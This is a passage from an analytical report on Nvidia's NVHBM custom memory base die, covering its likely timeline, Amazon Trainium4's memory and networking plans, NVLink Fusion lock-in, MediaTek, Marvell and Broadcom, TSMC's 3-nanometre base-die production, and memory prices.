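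It is reasonable to infer that Feynman will use NVHBM, because Nvidia intends to use the design in future GPUs and Feynman is supposed to have custom memory. The type of DRAM that would sit on top of the base die is less clear. Nvidia compares NVHBM with HBM4E, but by 2028 the memory makers may be close to HBM5. Samsung and Nvidia discussed a roadmap extending to HBM5 when their executives met in Seoul in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *Samsung Pursues Nvidia HBM4E Supply and LP40 Foundry Work After Seoul Bilateral* (2026).

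### Does TrendForce's 2025 timetable still hold?

A year to the day before Nvidia announced NVHBM, TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Plans 2027 HBM Logic Die Design* (2025) predicted much of it. It cited a Korean newspaper report that Nvidia would take over the design of the base die, also called the logic die, from the second half of 2027. TrendForce itself expected Nvidia to adopt standard HBM4E in the first half of 2027, then move to custom HBM4E from the second half of 2027 through 2028. SK hynix would supply both, and TSMC would make the base dies, first in a 12-nanometre process and then in a 3-nanometre one.

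The first half of that timetable is roughly on schedule. Tech Times reported that Samsung's HBM4E samples had reached Nvidia by early June 2026. *SK Hynix reportedly readies HBM4E samples for Nvidia as Samsung pulls ahead* (Tsai, 2026) gave July as the latest date for SK hynix's samples, and the company shipped them in June. Samsung's production schedule would leave some months to build up stock before Rubin Ultra. The main change is that Samsung has become a serious rival to SK hynix, the only supplier TrendForce named.

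Nvidia's announcement confirms that it is designing a base die but gives no date. Rubin Ultra is the only new GPU on Nvidia's roadmap for the second half of 2027, so if custom HBM4E goes into a GPU that year, it would presumably be Rubin Ultra.

That could happen without NVHBM. Rubin Ultra could use a custom base die that keeps the JEDEC interface, as in the simpler version of TSMC's C-HBM4E. Feynman could then move the controller into the stack. In that case, TrendForce's timetable would be right, but 2027 would be the wrong date for NVHBM.

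Samsung's plans also point to the later end of TrendForce's range. Its first custom HBM samples are not due until 2027, and mass production normally starts many months after samples. SK hynix could be faster, but on this evidence large volumes of custom HBM are more likely in 2028 than in 2027.

### What has Amazon confirmed?

Amazon has two separate arrangements with Nvidia, which some reports treat as one. The older one concerns the network. At AWS's re:Invent conference in December 2025, almost nine months before NVHBM became public, Nvidia announced that AWS would integrate NVLink Fusion for its Trainium4 chips.

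In August 2026 Nvidia stated that Annapurna Labs "will be the first to work on NVHBM". The same post repeated that Annapurna would support NVLink Fusion "starting with Trainium4", but did not name a chip that would use NVHBM. Nafea Bshara of Annapurna was no more specific in his endorsement. He looked forward to benefits for "future AWS infrastructure designs".

NVLink Fusion and NVHBM don't depend on each other inside the chip. NVLink Fusion connects a custom chip to Nvidia's network through an extra chiplet, a small die in the same package, while NVHBM replaces the interface to the memory stacks. Amazon can therefore use NVLink Fusion in Trainium4 and keep standard HBM.

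StorageReview's headline put Trainium4 "First in Line" for NVHBM, but the article linked the chip only to NVLink Fusion. HotHardware was more careful, writing that Amazon had committed to NVLink Fusion on Trainium4 and was apparently working on NVHBM "in some capacity too". Amir also pointed out that Annapurna hadn't said which chip would use NVHBM.

At re:Invent in December 2026, AWS chief executive Matt Garman promised that Trainium4 would have ten times the 4-bit (FP4) compute of Trainium3, five times the memory bandwidth and twice the memory capacity. He expected the first servers to enter production in the second half of 2027. In 2025, the targets had been six times the compute and four times the bandwidth, according to 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026).

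The new bandwidth target is 25% higher than the old one, which looks suspiciously close to the 30% that Nvidia advertises for NVHBM. But Amazon doesn't need NVHBM to reach it. AWS lists Trainium3 with 144 GB of memory and 4.9 TB/s of bandwidth, so the targets for Trainium4 come to 288 GB and about 24.5 TB/s. Industry reports cited by Faisal (2026), in *Amazon in Talks With Samsung and SK Hynix for Next-Gen Memory*, give the chip eight stacks. Each stack would then have to supply about 3.06 TB/s:

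3,060 × 8 ÷ 2,048 ≈ 12 Gb/s per pin

Samsung's current HBM4 nearly reaches that speed, and its HBM4E samples exceed it. The old target would have needed only about 9.6 Gb/s. Amazon could have raised the target simply because standard memory got faster.

Eight NVHBM stacks would probably deliver much more. If Nvidia's baseline is 12.8 Gb/s, they would supply about 34 TB/s, or seven times Trainium3's bandwidth, and AWS would have little reason to promise only five times.

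The 288 GB capacity target also fits standard HBM4. Eight stacks would provide it at 36 GB each, the capacity of a stack of twelve 24-gigabit dies. With eight of the 48 GB HBM4E stacks that Samsung and SK hynix are sampling, Trainium4 would have 384 GB, about 2.7 times as much as Trainium3.

The most direct evidence comes from Bshara, who confirmed on the sidelines of re:Invent that Trainium4 will use HBM4 and HBM4E, according to a Korea Economic Daily report relayed by Faisal. *Even Amazon is in line to buy Samsung's HBM4 chips* (Shaik, 2026) also reports that Amazon is negotiating with Samsung and SK hynix for both types. Amazon has not signed a supply contract.

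Because HBM4 and standard HBM4E share an interface, Amazon could launch Trainium4 with HBM4 and add HBM4E when enough of it is available. NVHBM would presumably require a second version of the processor die. Bshara might have used "HBM4E" loosely to include a custom stack with HBM4E DRAM, and Amazon could also release an NVHBM variant later. Still, he is the executive who endorsed NVHBM in August, and he had an obvious opportunity to mention it.

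Even Trainium4's networking isn't entirely settled. 智东西 described the chip's connections as NeuronLink, Amazon's own technology, with twice Trainium3's bandwidth and up to 1,152 chips linked together. AWS may offer Trainium4 with either NeuronLink or NVLink, in which case only some Trainium4 systems would use NVLink Fusion.

A successor to Trainium4 is therefore a more natural first Amazon chip for NVHBM, and it is unlikely to arrive before 2028. Amazon might get the underlying technology sooner by buying Nvidia's GPUs. It plans to install 2 million more of them in 2027 and 2028, according to PR Newswire's *亚马逊云科技和英伟达扩大战略合作，共建下一代AI基础设施*. The last of these could include Feynman GPUs if Nvidia keeps to its schedule.

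### From announcement to volume production

A custom memory stack has to go through several steps before a data centre can use it. Standard HBM4E is well ahead of NVHBM in nearly all of them:

| Step | Standard HBM4E | NVHBM |
|---|---|---|
| Design the base die and its interface | done | announced, with no completion date |
| Manufacture the base die | done for samples | not reported |
| Ship sample stacks to customers | Samsung in May 2026, SK hynix in June | not reported |
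| Design a processor with a matching interface | Rubin Ultra, due in 2027 | no chip named |
| Qualify the stacks with the processor | under way | not reported |
| Start volume production | planned by Samsung for the first half of 2027 | no date |

Nvidia has been inconsistent about how far validation has got. It wrote in its announcement that NVHBM "will be validated and offered by leading memory partners", but in its technical post it described the base-die technology as already "designed and validated with leading memory vendors". Both statements could be true if the memory makers have checked the design, in simulation or on test chips, but haven't yet tested finished stacks. Nvidia hasn't explained what the validation involved, and it doesn't mention a working stack in either post.

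Nvidia qualifies memory in phases, and TrendForce thought Nvidia might extend the second phase for HBM4 so that slower suppliers could catch up. With NVHBM, engineers can't complete the qualification tests until the matching processor exists, so a delay in either the memory or the processor delays both.

HBM4 gives a rough idea of how long it takes to get from memory samples to available servers. Samsung delivered samples to Nvidia in July 2025, and they had reportedly passed initial quality tests by late August. Some industry sources expected mass production as early as November, but Samsung started in February 2026, seven months after delivering the samples. AWS began offering Rubin servers ten months after that. Other customers may have received Rubin earlier, so the whole process may have taken less than 17 months.

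If the first NVHBM samples arrived in January 2027 and development then moved at the same speed as HBM4's, mass production would start around August 2027 and servers would follow by about June 2028. That would be soon enough for Feynman but too late for the first Trainium4 systems. NVHBM could take longer because more of it is new. It could also be further along than it appears, since Nvidia and the memory makers often exchange samples for months without announcing them.

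## Why does Nvidia offer it to companies that build rival chips?

Large cloud companies will build their own accelerators with or without Nvidia's help, so Nvidia is trying to sell them everything around the processor. NVLink Fusion already covered the network, the rack and the connection to CPUs, and NVHBM adds the connection to memory. Customers save engineering work but come to depend more on a competitor. The memory is the hardest part to give up because a customer would have to redesign its processor die to stop using NVHBM, while it could in principle keep that die and replace Nvidia's network chiplet.

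### What NVLink Fusion contains

Nvidia launched the programme in May 2025, with MediaTek, Marvell and Alchip among the first partners for custom AI chips (Nvidia, 2025). It is built around NVLink, a scale-up network that joins the accelerators in a rack so they can work as one large processor. Nvidia's product page says the current version connects 72 XPUs and future versions will connect up to 1,152.

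| Part | Function | Designer |
|---|---|---|
| Compute die | does the XPU's calculations | the customer, often with a chip-design firm |
| NVLink Fusion chiplet | connects the XPU to NVLink | Nvidia |
| NVLink switches | carry data between the XPUs in a rack | Nvidia |
| NVLink-C2C | connects the XPU to a CPU | Nvidia |
| MGX rack | holds, powers and cools the system | Nvidia, with parts from many suppliers |
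| NVHBM | supplies the memory, its controller and the matching PHY | Nvidia for the base die and PHY, memory makers for the DRAM |

Nvidia also sells the network cards and switches that connect racks to one another, and the software that manages them.

The customer keeps the compute die, which Counterpoint Research calls "the one piece hyperscalers insist on owning" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies). NVHBM makes that ownership slightly less complete because customers build Nvidia's PHY into their own chip design (凤凰网, *英伟达推出NVHBM，相比HBM4e带宽提升30%、功耗降低15%*, 2026).

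### Price and licensing

Nvidia hasn't published a price for NVHBM or the rest of NVLink Fusion. Tom's Hardware's *Why Nvidia just poured $2 billion into AI ASIC competitor Marvell* reports that every NVLink Fusion system must include at least one Nvidia product, such as a CPU, GPU or switch, and that Nvidia decides which companies receive an NVLink licence. The article appeared months before NVHBM, so it doesn't settle whether the memory would count as the required product.

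It is also unclear how Nvidia would earn money from NVHBM. Nvidia says memory makers will offer it, so customers will presumably buy finished stacks from them. Nvidia could then charge the customer for a licence, collect a royalty from the memory maker, or sell the base dies. A licence or royalty would spare Nvidia from buying expensive DRAM and reselling it, as Broadcom, the largest designer of custom AI chips, does. Broadcom's finance chief, Amie Thuener, said on its September earnings call that the growing memory content of its XPUs was reducing its gross margin, according to Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*.

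Amir reports that companies can get NVHBM only through NVLink Fusion, but chips with NVHBM may not all have to use NVLink. In a joint statement with MediaTek, Nvidia (2026) says customers can tailor "connectivity, memory, packaging" and other features to their needs, which suggests some freedom to choose parts. Nvidia hasn't said whether a customer could take the memory alone and connect its chips with a competing network.

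### Nvidia's case to customers

Nvidia's main argument is that building an XPU takes a lot of work that doesn't make the chip better than its competitors. The customer has to connect several dies, qualify the memory, design the package and get the rack into production. In its technical post, Nvidia singles out memory qualification and package integration as possible bottlenecks.

With standard HBM, a customer that wants to buy from three suppliers has to test its controller against three different base dies. NVHBM would replace those dies with one design that already contains the controller, so the customer could do much of the integration once. The customer would also no longer need to design or license a controller, though it would still have to test each supplier's finished stacks. Nvidia hasn't said how many months or engineers this would save.

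Delays are a problem in this business. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said on the September call that Broadcom was already shipping its version of the newest TPU, Google's own accelerator, while MediaTek's version was behind despite an earlier start. Tan has an interest in making a competitor look slow, but if he is right, a design firm like MediaTek has good reason to want components that someone else has already tested.

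Smaller companies could benefit even more, since they can't spread the cost of a rack and a network over millions of chips. d-Matrix, which makes chips for AI inference, will connect its next XPU, Raptor, to NVLink and install it in Nvidia's racks. Nvidia describes this as a "lower-risk path" from chip design to large-scale use. The announcement shows that the network and racks appeal to a small competitor, but it isn't evidence of demand for NVHBM.

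Nvidia also promotes racks that can work side by side. A cloud company could, for example, run prefill on Nvidia's GPUs and decode on its own XPUs. If both kinds of chip fit the same rack design, the company can prepare a data centre's power and cooling before deciding how many of each to install. This gives companies that already own many Nvidia racks a strong reason to choose NVLink Fusion. It is not much of a reason to choose NVHBM, because an XPU with standard HBM could use the same rack design equally well.

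### What Nvidia gains

Custom chips are a large business. On its September call, Broadcom reported quarterly AI chip revenue of $16.7 billion, more than three times as much as a year earlier. XPUs made up 73% of that revenue. The company expects $230 billion in fiscal 2028. Tan claimed that an XPU costs less than half as much as a GPU for the same work. Broadcom sells XPUs, so the claim is not independent, but customers evidently find the savings large enough to keep ordering.

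Nvidia measures its opportunity in revenue per gigawatt of data centre capacity. On *NVIDIA's Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held the day it announced NVHBM, its finance chief, Colette Kress, put that revenue at about $18 billion for the Hopper generation, $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin. Much of the growth comes from selling CPUs, network equipment and other parts along with the GPUs. A gigawatt of XPUs on a competitor's network could bring Nvidia almost nothing. If NVLink Fusion brought in a tenth of the Vera Rubin figure (an assumption for illustration), Nvidia would receive $4 billion in revenue from the same gigawatt.

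Counterpoint Research sees this as the purpose of NVHBM. It argues that Nvidia can now sell the network, rack, system design, software and memory subsystem for an accelerator without building the accelerator. It considers this the same kind of business that Broadcom and Marvell built their custom-chip divisions on. Writing for DIGITIMES, Weng similarly describes NVHBM as extending Nvidia's "moat from GPUs to the memory architecture" of custom chips. In Weng's account, Nvidia wants to define how those chips connect to both memory and the scale-up network.

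Other analysts had made the same argument about the network alone. Burke (2026), in *Will NVIDIA Investment Accelerate Marvell’s XPU Growth?*, expected NVLink Fusion to make data centres more varied while strengthening Nvidia's control over them. IEEE ComSoc's *Nvidia–MediaTek Deepen AI Platform Collaboration* argues that Nvidia is bringing custom chips into NVLink to keep them from moving to open networks.

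This reading fits what Nvidia tells investors. Kress described a "full stack AI factory platform" that takes a bigger share of data centre spending. Counterpoint goes further and claims that whoever controls the base die controls the platform around it. That claim is harder to accept because Broadcom has built an enormous XPU business without publicly offering its own base die, and Nvidia has not yet shipped one.

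### MediaTek, Marvell and Broadcom

Most companies that want an XPU hire a design firm to turn their plans into a chip that a factory can make. Nvidia has invested in two of the most important of these firms.

**MediaTek**, a Taiwanese company best known for phone chips, agreed on 31 August 2026 to offer the NVLink Fusion platform to its own XPU customers. The joint statement lists NVHBM as one of the platform's three main technologies, along with the NVLink chiplet and NVLink-C2C. Nvidia also invested $3.5 billion in MediaTek's convertible bonds, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. It bought about 90% of the $3.9 billion issue (Liu, 2026, *Nvidia takes US$3.5 billion of MediaTek's record US$3.9 billion convertible bond*). MediaTek confirmed the amount (Focus Taiwan, 2026, *Nvidia invests US$3.5B in MediaTek's record US$3.9B bond offering*).

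Counterpoint concludes that MediaTek gives NVHBM a sales channel to customers Nvidia doesn't reach directly. The companies' statement supports this but includes no customer names or sales forecast. MediaTek's chief executive, Rick Tsai, connected the investment with NVLink Fusion and with the two companies' joint work on chips for PCs and cars, so it isn't purely a payment for adopting NVLink Fusion. MediaTek had been an NVLink Fusion partner since the launch in 2025, so the agreement expanded an existing relationship.

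**Marvell** received $2 billion from Nvidia in March 2026. Marvell agreed to provide custom XPUs and networking compatible with NVLink Fusion, while Nvidia supplies CPUs, network cards, switches and the NVLink connection (Marvell, 2026). The announcement came five months before NVHBM and doesn't mention custom memory. Marvell has its own competing design for custom HBM and hasn't said whether it will offer Nvidia's instead. Marvell lists "litigation and/or regulatory actions related to the partnership" among the risks, but such warnings are routine, and this one doesn't refer to antitrust law.

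Marvell's role is awkward because it helps Amazon develop its Trainium chips. Amazon's cloud division is Marvell's largest custom-chip customer, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia therefore has a stake in a company that helps customers such as Amazon buy fewer GPUs, but it can also earn money from some of the racks that use the resulting chips.

**Broadcom** has stayed outside NVLink Fusion. Counterpoint describes it as "hit and helped at once" because Nvidia has entered its business with a base-die design that Broadcom can't match, but Broadcom is now the only large design firm without ties to Nvidia. Customers who want to limit their ties to Nvidia might therefore prefer Broadcom.

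Both parts of that judgement are a little too strong. Broadcom hasn't announced a product like NVHBM, but it is reportedly one of SK hynix's custom HBM customers, and in September Tan named HBM integration as one of Broadcom's main strengths. MediaTek and Marvell offer NVLink Fusion as an option, and neither has said that its customers must use it.

Broadcom's results show no damage so far. It has six XPU customers, including Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and plans several generations of chips with some of them. Neither executives nor analysts mentioned NVLink Fusion or NVHBM on its September call. Nvidia will probably find its first NVHBM customers elsewhere, among companies such as Amazon or clients of MediaTek and Marvell.

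### How hard would it be to leave?

Tom's Hardware calls NVLink Fusion a form of "soft ecosystem lock-in". The cost of leaving differs greatly from one part to another:

| Nvidia part | What the customer would have to change | Open alternative |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink Fusion chiplet | the chiplet, the package and some software | UALink or Ethernet |
| NVLink switches | switches and cabling in every new rack | UALink or Ethernet switches |
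| NVLink-C2C | the link to the CPU, and perhaps the CPU | PCI Express, with less bandwidth |
| NVHBM | the compute die, the interposer and the memory stacks | standard HBM4E |

An open standard, UCIe, makes the network easier to replace than it first appears. A custom XPU connects to Nvidia's bridge chiplet over UCIe, according to *Scaling AI Inference with NVIDIA NVLink Fusion* (2025), a copy of an Nvidia post on brainai-pro.pages.dev. If another company made a UCIe chiplet for a different network, and it supported the same functions, the customer might be able to keep its compute die. The customer would still have to adapt the package and the software that coordinates the chips.

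NVHBM has no such shortcut. Its PHY is part of the compute die and works only with Nvidia's base die. To return to standard HBM4E, the customer would have to add a wider PHY and a memory controller, design a new interposer and test the memory again. Going by the saving in the Riverside simulation, the added circuits would take up about 67 square millimetres on a die with four stacks, or 8% of an 800-square-millimetre chip, and the customer would probably have to remove arithmetic circuits to make room.

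Most of this cost falls on a customer that wants to switch in the middle of a generation. Chip designers rework the compute die for each new generation, so they can return to standard memory then if they decide early enough. A customer that keeps adopting Nvidia's next version stays dependent for longer. Nvidia offers NVLink Fusion with each generation of its racks and encourages XPU designers to develop their chips alongside its own roadmap.

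UALink, the open alternative to NVLink, comes from a group that includes AMD, Intel and Broadcom. Its specification supports up to 1,024 accelerators in one network, more than NVLink does. But Tom's Hardware noted in spring 2026 that UALink had not yet shipped in production hardware, while NVLink was already in wide use.

Ethernet is probably the more serious competitor for now. Broadcom's Charlie Kawwas said in September that XPU customers already used its Tomahawk 6 switch for scale-up networks, and that some were moving to the faster-responding Tomahawk Ultra. Broadcom argued in effect that Ethernet is open and anybody can connect to it, whereas Nvidia licenses NVLink to partners of its choice. IEEE ComSoc expects Ethernet to be used between racks and NVLink inside them, where chips need short delays and a consistent view of shared memory, though Broadcom's sales suggest that the boundary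 isn't that firm.

None of these networks replaces NVHBM, because they connect accelerators to one another and not to their memory. UCIe could do both in principle, but attaching HBM through it is still a proposal. An XPU company that wants an open memory interface from several suppliers today has to use JEDEC's wide bus, which is proven but takes up more of the processor die.

### Why Amazon might accept the dependence

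Amazon already depends on Nvidia for GPUs. Verdict reported that Amazon's plan to install 2 million more, its use of Nvidia's CPUs and the work on custom memory are all part of one expanded collaboration. Amazon may have received better terms or earlier deliveries for agreeing to work on NVHBM, but neither company has said so. Even if it did not, a common rack design would be useful to Amazon because it operates so many Nvidia systems alongside its own.

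Amazon also doesn't have to rely on NVHBM soon, because it has its own NeuronLink network and Trainium4 apparently uses standard memory. It can study the design, compare it with the memory makers' own custom products, and adopt it for a single generation if the gains are real. Being the first customer may also give Amazon some influence over the design, which matters because later customers will have to use the same base die.

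Smaller companies would save the most engineering work with NVHBM, but they would also find it hardest to leave. They probably couldn't afford to develop a second version of their chip with standard HBM as insurance, and they would have little power to resist a price increase. They would presumably also have to tell Nvidia, a direct competitor, how much memory their next chip needs and when.

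## Who will make NVHBM?

Nvidia designs the NVHBM base die but hasn't named any of the companies that will manufacture the memory. In its announcement, Nvidia said only that NVHBM will be "available from multiple memory providers". A Korean newspaper, citing unnamed industry sources, reported in October 2026 that Nvidia wants TSMC to make the base dies in a 3-nanometre process, and Samsung, SK hynix and Micron to stack their own DRAM on top. This is easy to believe for SK hynix, which already gets base dies from TSMC, and for Micron, which is about to. Samsung has reportedly agreed too, which is more surprising because it owns a competing foundry (a contract chip factory).

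### From design to finished package

SK hynix's HBM4 shows how companies could divide the work. Under the plan described in The Asia Business Daily's *TSMC "Direct Production of HBM4 Base Die"* (2024), TSMC builds the transistors of the base die, forms the through-silicon vias and adds the layers of wiring. SK hynix then tests the wafers, assembles the stacks and tests each finished stack. In *NVIDIA輝達NVHBM系列 2*, 陳 (2026) expects NVHBM to follow the same route, after which the stacks return to TSMC for CoWoS packaging beside the processor. 陳 cites no sources, but accelerator companies very often use TSMC for this packaging.

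| Step | Company | Basis | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design the base die | Nvidia | Nvidia's announcement | an error in the controller's logic |
| Make the base die | TSMC | press report from unnamed sources | a defective transistor or via |
| Make the DRAM dies | Samsung, SK hynix and Micron | same press report; Nvidia has named no supplier | weak or dead memory cells |
| Stack the dies and test the stack | the same memory makers | usual practice for HBM4 | a cracked die or a bad joint |
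| Mount the stack beside the processor | probably TSMC | usual practice for accelerators | a bad connection to the interposer |

SK hynix builds a memory stack by placing all the dies on top of one another, joining them in a single heating step and filling the gaps with a protective compound, according to Tom's Hardware's coverage of the company's Hot Chips talk. The finished stack can be at most 775 microns thick, the thickness of a standard logic wafer. A thicker stack would stick up above the processor and get in the way of the cooling plate. To fit 16 layers, SK hynix thins the DRAM dies to about 50 microns and makes the gaps between them half the size of those in a 12-layer stack. An NVHBM base die would have to fit within the same limit.

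The contracts between these companies are private, so outsiders don't know who pays for a faulty stack, but tests can help show where a defect arose. If the memory maker finds a dead base die while testing the wafers, the defect probably arose at TSMC. If the base die passes but the finished stack fails, the DRAM or the stacking is a more likely cause. If a stack passes every test and then fails next to a hot processor, it is much harder to blame one company.

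Responsibility for defects also depends on who buys the base dies. A memory maker that orders them from TSMC and sells complete stacks would presumably be responsible to its customers for the whole stack. The headline *輝達一聲令下！三星破天荒首度當台積電客戶 3奈米製程成關鍵* (黃, 2026) calls Samsung a first-time TSMC customer, which suggests this arrangement. If Nvidia instead bought the base dies and sent them to the memory makers, Nvidia would probably be responsible for any defects in the dies.

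Nvidia would be responsible for any mistake in the controller, and because the suppliers would share its design, the mistake could affect all of their stacks at once. With standard HBM, a customer can turn to the other two makers when one maker's base die has a flaw.

### The report about TSMC's 3-nanometre process

The Seoul Economic Daily published the story on 18 October 2026, and Reuters' *Samsung to use TSMC technology for Nvidia’s next-generation memory chips* (2026) relayed it the same day. Nvidia had reportedly asked all three memory makers to use TSMC's process for the base dies and sixth-generation DRAM for the core dies, the DRAM dies above the base die. Samsung accepted after an internal review, but plans to keep in-house production for standard HBM and other customers' custom products. Reuters did not report a response from SK hynix or Micron.

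Reuters attributed everything to the newspaper and did not confirm it independently. The Taiwanese articles, one by 黃 and the other *破天荒！韓媒：三星應輝達要求 下一代HBM基礎晶粒採用台積電3奈米製程* by 張 (2026), also draw on the Korean story, so they don't corroborate it. 黃 cautions that the production schedule and the size of the orders are unconfirmed. There appears to have been no public confirmation or denial since.

Some earlier reporting supports the story. In September, *삼성도 TSMC와 손잡나…‘맞춤형 HBM’이 허문 반도체 경계* (권, 2026) reported that Samsung was considering TSMC's process for custom base dies, but reportedly had no firm contract with any customer to use it at the time. Hsiao mentioned similar reports the same day.

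Reuters doesn't say which of TSMC's 3-nanometre processes Nvidia wants. N3P is the obvious candidate, since TSMC's *A Shared Commitment to Energy-Efficient AI* names it for custom HBM4E.

According to the Korean newspaper, Samsung has never before worked with TSMC at the manufacturing stage of HBM. However, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build base dies for HBM4 memory* (2024) reported that a TSMC director listed Samsung, SK hynix and Micron that year as partners for integrating HBM4. Samsung later made its HBM4 base dies in its own foundry.

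### Why does the controller need a logic process?

Until HBM3E, memory makers built base dies on their DRAM production lines, which specialise in packing in tiny cells that hold a charge. The transistors from these lines are flat, while foundries use FinFETs, which have a raised fin that gives better control of the current. According to TrendForce's *Memory Giants Diverge on HBM Base Die* (2025), the flat transistors lag behind FinFETs in speed, signal quality and power efficiency.

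A base die that mainly relays signals can use slow transistors. Micron makes its HBM4 base dies on a DRAM process, although Tom's Hardware described the wiring for HBM4's 2,048 connections as nearly impossible on such a process. NVHBM is more demanding because its base die also has to run the memory controller and a faster link.

A logic process also saves power by running at a lower voltage. HBM3E base dies use 1.1 volts, while TSMC's 12-nanometre process for HBM4 base dies needs 0.8 and N3P needs 0.75, according to TrendForce. Since the energy for switching a circuit rises with the square of the voltage, the change in voltage alone would have these effects:

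- from 1.1 to 0.8 volts: (0.8 ÷ 1.1)² ≈ 0.53, or 47% less energy
- from 1.1 to 0.75 volts: (0.75 ÷ 1.1)² ≈ 0.46, or 54% less energy

Most of the saving therefore comes from leaving the DRAM process, and a smaller part from choosing 3 nanometres over 12. TSMC's estimates show the same pattern, with the 12-nanometre process 1.5 times as efficient as the DRAM process and the 3-nanometre process, N3P, twice as efficient.

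陳 gives a different reason, arguing that older processes can't fit such a complex controller into the limited area of a base die. That is doubtful. Going by the Riverside simulation, the controller itself would take up less than 2 of the base die's roughly 100 square millimetres. The vias and the link also need space, but the die could probably hold a controller several times that size.

These arguments are reasons to use an advanced logic process, but not specifically a 3-nanometre one. Samsung already makes HBM4 base dies at 4 nanometres, and TSMC has offered a 5-nanometre process for them. Nvidia may simply want to use circuits already developed for TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Preparing such circuits takes time. GUC sent its HBM4 PHY for N3P to the factory in March 2025 and didn't expect to validate it with memory samples until early 2026.

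### One process for three suppliers

According to 張, Nvidia made the request because each memory maker produces base dies differently, so the same design might not perform equally well in every supplier's stacks. A single process would also reduce the work of validating each supplier's product.

When engineers turn a chip's logic into a physical layout, they have to arrange the circuits for one foundry's transistors and wiring rules. If Samsung used its own 4-nanometre process and SK hynix used TSMC's 12-nanometre one, Nvidia would need two layouts of the same controller. The two versions could differ in speed, power use and how much they heat the DRAM. An XPU designer who wanted to be able to use either version would have to plan for the slower and hotter one.

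If TSMC makes all the base dies in one process, Nvidia can use the same layout for the controller and the link in every supplier's stack. It can then concentrate on testing how that layout works with each maker's DRAM. The base dies may still differ, because each memory maker has its own via arrangement and DRAM timing.

The requirement for sixth-generation DRAM makes the stacks somewhat more alike. This generation, which the industry calls 1c, is the sixth in the 10-nanometre class of DRAM processes and is numbered separately from the generations of HBM. Each company develops its own 1c process, so Samsung's and Micron's dies would be comparable but not identical.

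The request would affect the three companies differently. Samsung already uses 1c DRAM in HBM4, while SK hynix and Micron use the older 1b, according to TrendForce. SK hynix was reportedly planning to switch to 1c for HBM4E anyway. Micron would have to use a newer DRAM process than it does in HBM4.

黃 also reports that NVHBM builds on HBM4E, which makes HBM5 DRAM unlikely for the first version.

1c DRAM could help Nvidia reach its bandwidth target, but it wouldn't set NVHBM apart from the best standard memory. Samsung's standard HBM4E also builds on the company's experience with 1c DRAM, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Unveils HBM4E for the First Time at GTC*.

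The stacks may also differ in cooling. At Hot Chips, SK hynix said it couldn't add its new cooling blocks to any HBM generation already in design, so its NVHBM stacks may lack them.

Relying on one foundry also creates a supply risk. If TSMC's 3-nanometre production stopped, all three memory makers would run out of base dies. Three sources of DRAM would still protect customers if one memory maker had problems, and NVIDIA lists "supply resiliency" among the benefits of NVHBM.

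### How the three suppliers make base dies now

Nvidia's reported request would change Samsung's usual arrangement much more than SK hynix's or Micron's:

| Supplier | Base die for HBM4 | Plans for HBM4E | Reported position on NVHBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | own foundry, 4 nm | own foundry, 4 nm | accepted TSMC's 3 nm process |
| SK hynix | TSMC, reportedly 12 nm | TSMC, reportedly 12 or 3 nm depending on the product | Nvidia's request reported, but no answer |
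| Micron | own DRAM process | TSMC | Nvidia's request reported, but no answer |

**Samsung** has long advertised that it can make the DRAM, produce the base die and package the result in-house, and it planned to continue doing so. In March 2026, its head of memory development, Sangjun Hwang, said Samsung would introduce a 2-nanometre base die with HBM5, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Applying 4nm Process to HBM4, Wafer Evaluation Underway*. Using its own foundry may also save Samsung money, since industry sources estimated in 2025 that TSMC's dies could make up as much as 20% of SK hynix's HBM4 production costs.

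Samsung therefore has a good reason to limit the exception to NVHBM. In September, 陳 predicted that choosing TSMC would shut out Samsung's foundry and undermine Samsung's all-in-one offer. The October report supports only part of this prediction. Samsung's foundry would lose the NVHBM base die, but its memory division would still sell and stack the DRAM.

**SK hynix** would have to change the least. In 2024 it agreed to work with TSMC on HBM4, and the chairmen of TSMC and SK hynix's parent group met on 3 June 2026 to discuss base dies and custom memory (Wang, 2026, *HBM4 supply in focus as SK's Chey meets TSMC's Wei*). In March, according to TrendForce, SK hynix was considering TSMC's 3-nanometre process and 1c DRAM for HBM4E, the same combination Nvidia reportedly requested seven months later.

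SK hynix may also want a second foundry. Hsiao mentions a report that SK hynix was considering Intel as well as TSMC. Few details are public, and nothing connects the idea with NVHBM. If Nvidia insists on TSMC, SK hynix could use Intel only for its other base dies.

**Micron** kept using its own DRAM process for HBM4 mainly because of the cost of switching, according to a Korean report relayed by TrendForce in 2025. The report warned that Micron could fall behind with customers such as Nvidia that want faster memory. Micron will move to TSMC for both standard and custom versions of the next generation, HBM4E, according to DIGITIMES's *TSMC reportedly set to take over base-die production in HBM4E generation*. NVHBM would therefore fit Micron's existing plans, though Micron hasn't announced that it will supply NVHBM.

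### Samsung's foundry as a reserve

Samsung may still make some NVHBM base dies. An unnamed source told the Seoul Economic Daily that Samsung was assessing whether its foundry could make them if demand exceeded TSMC's capacity. 黃 adds that Samsung is considering its 2-nanometre process for this.

Before Samsung could make the base die in its own factory, engineers would have to redesign TSMC's layout for Samsung's transistors, make new masks (the patterns that print the circuits) and test the result with the DRAM and the processor. Samsung would need to begin this work well before a shortage to be useful as a backup supplier.

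Nvidia would also have to approve a second version of the base die, and Reuters doesn't report whether Nvidia is willing to. A second version would bring back some of the differences that Nvidia reportedly wants to avoid. It could still be worthwhile if customers tested both versions in advance, or if Samsung's version went into only one XPU.

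## What does NVHBM change during the memory shortage?

NVHBM will probably do little to relieve the memory shortage. Nvidia has not announced a cut in DRAM per stack, and volume production is unlikely before 2028, when the research firm TrendForce expects ordinary DRAM to start getting cheaper. The design could get more work out of each gigabyte of memory. It may also help Nvidia bargain with the memory makers once they have stacks to spare, but at present they can sell everything they make.

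### Prices and sold-out production

TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Reported 15% Server Hike Boosts Samsung, SK hynix* (2026) cites a Korean report that some prices for DDR5, the ordinary memory in servers and PCs, nearly quadrupled in the year to August 2026. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that TrendForce estimated a 13–18% rise in contract prices for ordinary DRAM in the third quarter of 2026 and forecast a smaller rise of 10–15% for the fourth. HBM price increases are growing, from 8–13% in the third quarter to a forecast 15–20% in the fourth.

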